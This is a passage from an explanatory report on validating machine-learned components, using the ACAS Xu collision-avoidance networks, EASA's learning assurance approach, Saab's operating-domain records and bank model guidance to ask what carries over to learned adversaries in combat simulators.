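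They found real failures within a minute. In one, the drone was already moving out of the path of an aircraft behind it when the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees. Those two angles are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. A reviewer could have objected to that way of writing angles before anyone trained the network. Finding and explaining these failures did not require reading the network's weights.

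Some of the failures may come from the design of ACAS Xu and not from the networks. In one case, the system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the drone was too slow to get away. The tables might have done no better.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only for the version with rounded inputs and only under narrow conditions. One proof covered drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is close to or above the speed of sound and faster than most drones can fly. Another covered only one pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the drone and 185 for the intruder. They found another collision when the drone flew at 964 feet per second.

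Random testing was a poor substitute because it produced so few collisions. Among 1.5 million random encounters at constant relative altitude, an average of 17 ended in a collision. When the relative altitude changed, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million would have contained no collisions. Simulations are also commonly used to compare collision counts with and without the system. By that measure, a system can look beneficial even if it steers some aircraft into collisions they would otherwise have avoided.

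### European learning assurance

ACAS Xu networks are trained to reproduce an existing table, but most learned functions in aircraft would have no such table. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach for these functions called learning assurance, which it set out most fully in a 2024 concept paper. In conventional aviation software, an inspector must be able to trace each requirement to the code that meets it. Nobody can do that with a network's weights, so EASA shifts much of the scrutiny to the data and the training process.

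In aviation, the developer first states an operational design domain, the conditions in which the learned component is supposed to work. The data must be accurate, traceable to their source, and complete and representative for that domain. Training, tuning and final testing each need a separate dataset. The developer must show that the trained model generalizes to new data and tolerates disturbances, and then check it again in the form that will run on the aircraft.

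For the radar network, the stated domain would be large aircraft over land, seen by one type of radar. The process gives no reason to trust a component outside its domain. In that case an aircraft can often switch the function off and hand control to the pilot, but a simulator still needs a detection range when a stealthy target appears in the middle of a battle.

### Saab's records of operating domains

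An operating domain is more useful if a simulator can check it automatically. Engineers at Saab, the Swedish aircraft manufacturer, have worked on this for large simulators whose users can't study every model. In *Objectively Defined Intended Uses, a Prerequisite to Efficient MBSE*, Rosenlund, Hällqvist and colleagues (2024) treated each model as a black box and ran it to find where it works.

The example was an aircraft cooling system and the equipment it cools. For each test, software chose a combination of inputs, such as altitude and speed, let the model settle and recorded the result. It then drew a boundary around the combinations for which the model met the requirement. A box with a minimum and maximum for each input fitted badly because it included combinations that failed. A convex hull, the tightest shape without dents that contains the chosen points, fitted better. The proposed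 machine-readable record contains the boundary, the requirement, and the share and location of any failures inside the boundary.

When two models run together, the combined system should be reliable only where their domains overlap:

system domain = domain of model 1 ∩ domain of model 2.

Rosenlund and colleagues ran 300 tests on one model, 800 on the other and 500 on the two together. They found results consistent with this rule, but call for tests on other systems before drawing strong conclusions. Both models had nine inputs, so even 800 tests leave most combinations of conditions untried, just as 10,000 log entries do with ten variables.

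The cooling models consist of physical equations, and the tests checked only that they ran without crashes or numerical errors, at a reasonable speed, and reached a steady final state. The radar network would pass all of these tests at 0.01 square meters, where it returns 153 km without warning. For a learned component, the record would need an accuracy requirement, and therefore correct answers to compare with. The format could still be valuable for such components, because a simulator could warn the analyst whenever a battle moves outside the recorded domain.

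Rosenlund and colleagues go further and argue that if every requirement were explicit and measurable, validation would be unnecessary and only verification would remain. The conflict between the ACAS Xu tables and the list of properties is a good reason to doubt this, because both were explicit and a person still had to judge which was right.

### Accepted practices and proven ones

Supervisors can accept a practice without evidence that it prevents errors. The bank guidance consists of expectations, and neither the 2011 nor the 2026 text compares losses at banks that evaluated conceptual soundness with losses at banks that did not. The supervisors based both texts mainly on their own and the industry's experience, so neither the adoption of the 2011 text nor its withdrawal shows whether its methods worked. The surveys that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite record which explanation methods firms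 use. To learn whether those methods help, researchers could plant errors in credit models, as Barlas did with epidemic models, and count how many the validators find.

The work on ACAS Xu is better evidence because it counts actual failures. Checking single advisories exposed some faulty networks, and checking whole encounters exposed collisions that 1.5 million simulations could easily have missed. These results suggest that the methods can detect errors in one small system with precise rules. There are no comparable results yet for EASA's process or Saab's records.

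### What carries over to a combat simulator

| | Credit model | ACAS Xu networks | Learned enemy in a combat simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | Thousands a year | Few real collisions, but well-understood flight dynamics | Few or none |
| Specification | Partial theory and simpler models | Five tables and a list of properties | Doctrine and intelligence estimates |
| Inputs | A borrower's records | Five numbers per network | The state of a battle |

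Monitoring detects a model's errors more easily when outcomes are frequent. Suppose a bank has 100,000 loans and its model predicts that 2 percent will default within a year. If defaults were independent, chance would rarely move the total more than about 90 away from 2,000, so a true rate of 2.2 percent, or 2,200 defaults, would be obvious. Now suppose a simulator predicts that a radar will detect an aircraft on 90 percent of sorties, and a program flies 30 sorties. The expected number of detections is 27, but 24 would not be surprising. Since 24 is also the number expected at a true rate of 80 percent, the program could easily miss an error of that size.

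Even banks have this advantage mainly in ordinary times. A recession causes many defaults at once, so defaults are not independent, and recessions are rare. The 2011 guidance specifically warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic in calm periods. A military that validates a simulator on peacetime exercises has a more severe version of this problem.

The aviation methods carry over best to emulators. If the original simulation is still available, a developer can use it as a reference, the way the ACAS Xu researchers used their tables, and can prove properties of the emulator if it has few inputs. A network fitted to radar logs has no such reference, but a physicist can write properties for it, for example that a larger cross-section never shortens the detection range. The straight-line fit satisfies that property, so the list would also need to require that range grow with the fourth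 root of cross-section, or limit the range for a target that reflects nothing.

A tactician could list a few firm rules for a learned enemy pilot, such as never flying into the ground, and a tester could search for violations. Most of what matters about an enemy is harder to state as a rule, so a proof that the pilot follows the firm rules would not show an official whether its tactics were realistic.

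The bank and aviation texts, like the Pentagon's manual for testing AI-enabled weapons, offer the least help with components that use reinforcement learning or generate text. SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, and EASA's 2024 paper left reinforcement learning for later. None of these texts therefore gives developers an accepted method for validating a language model that plays an enemy commander.
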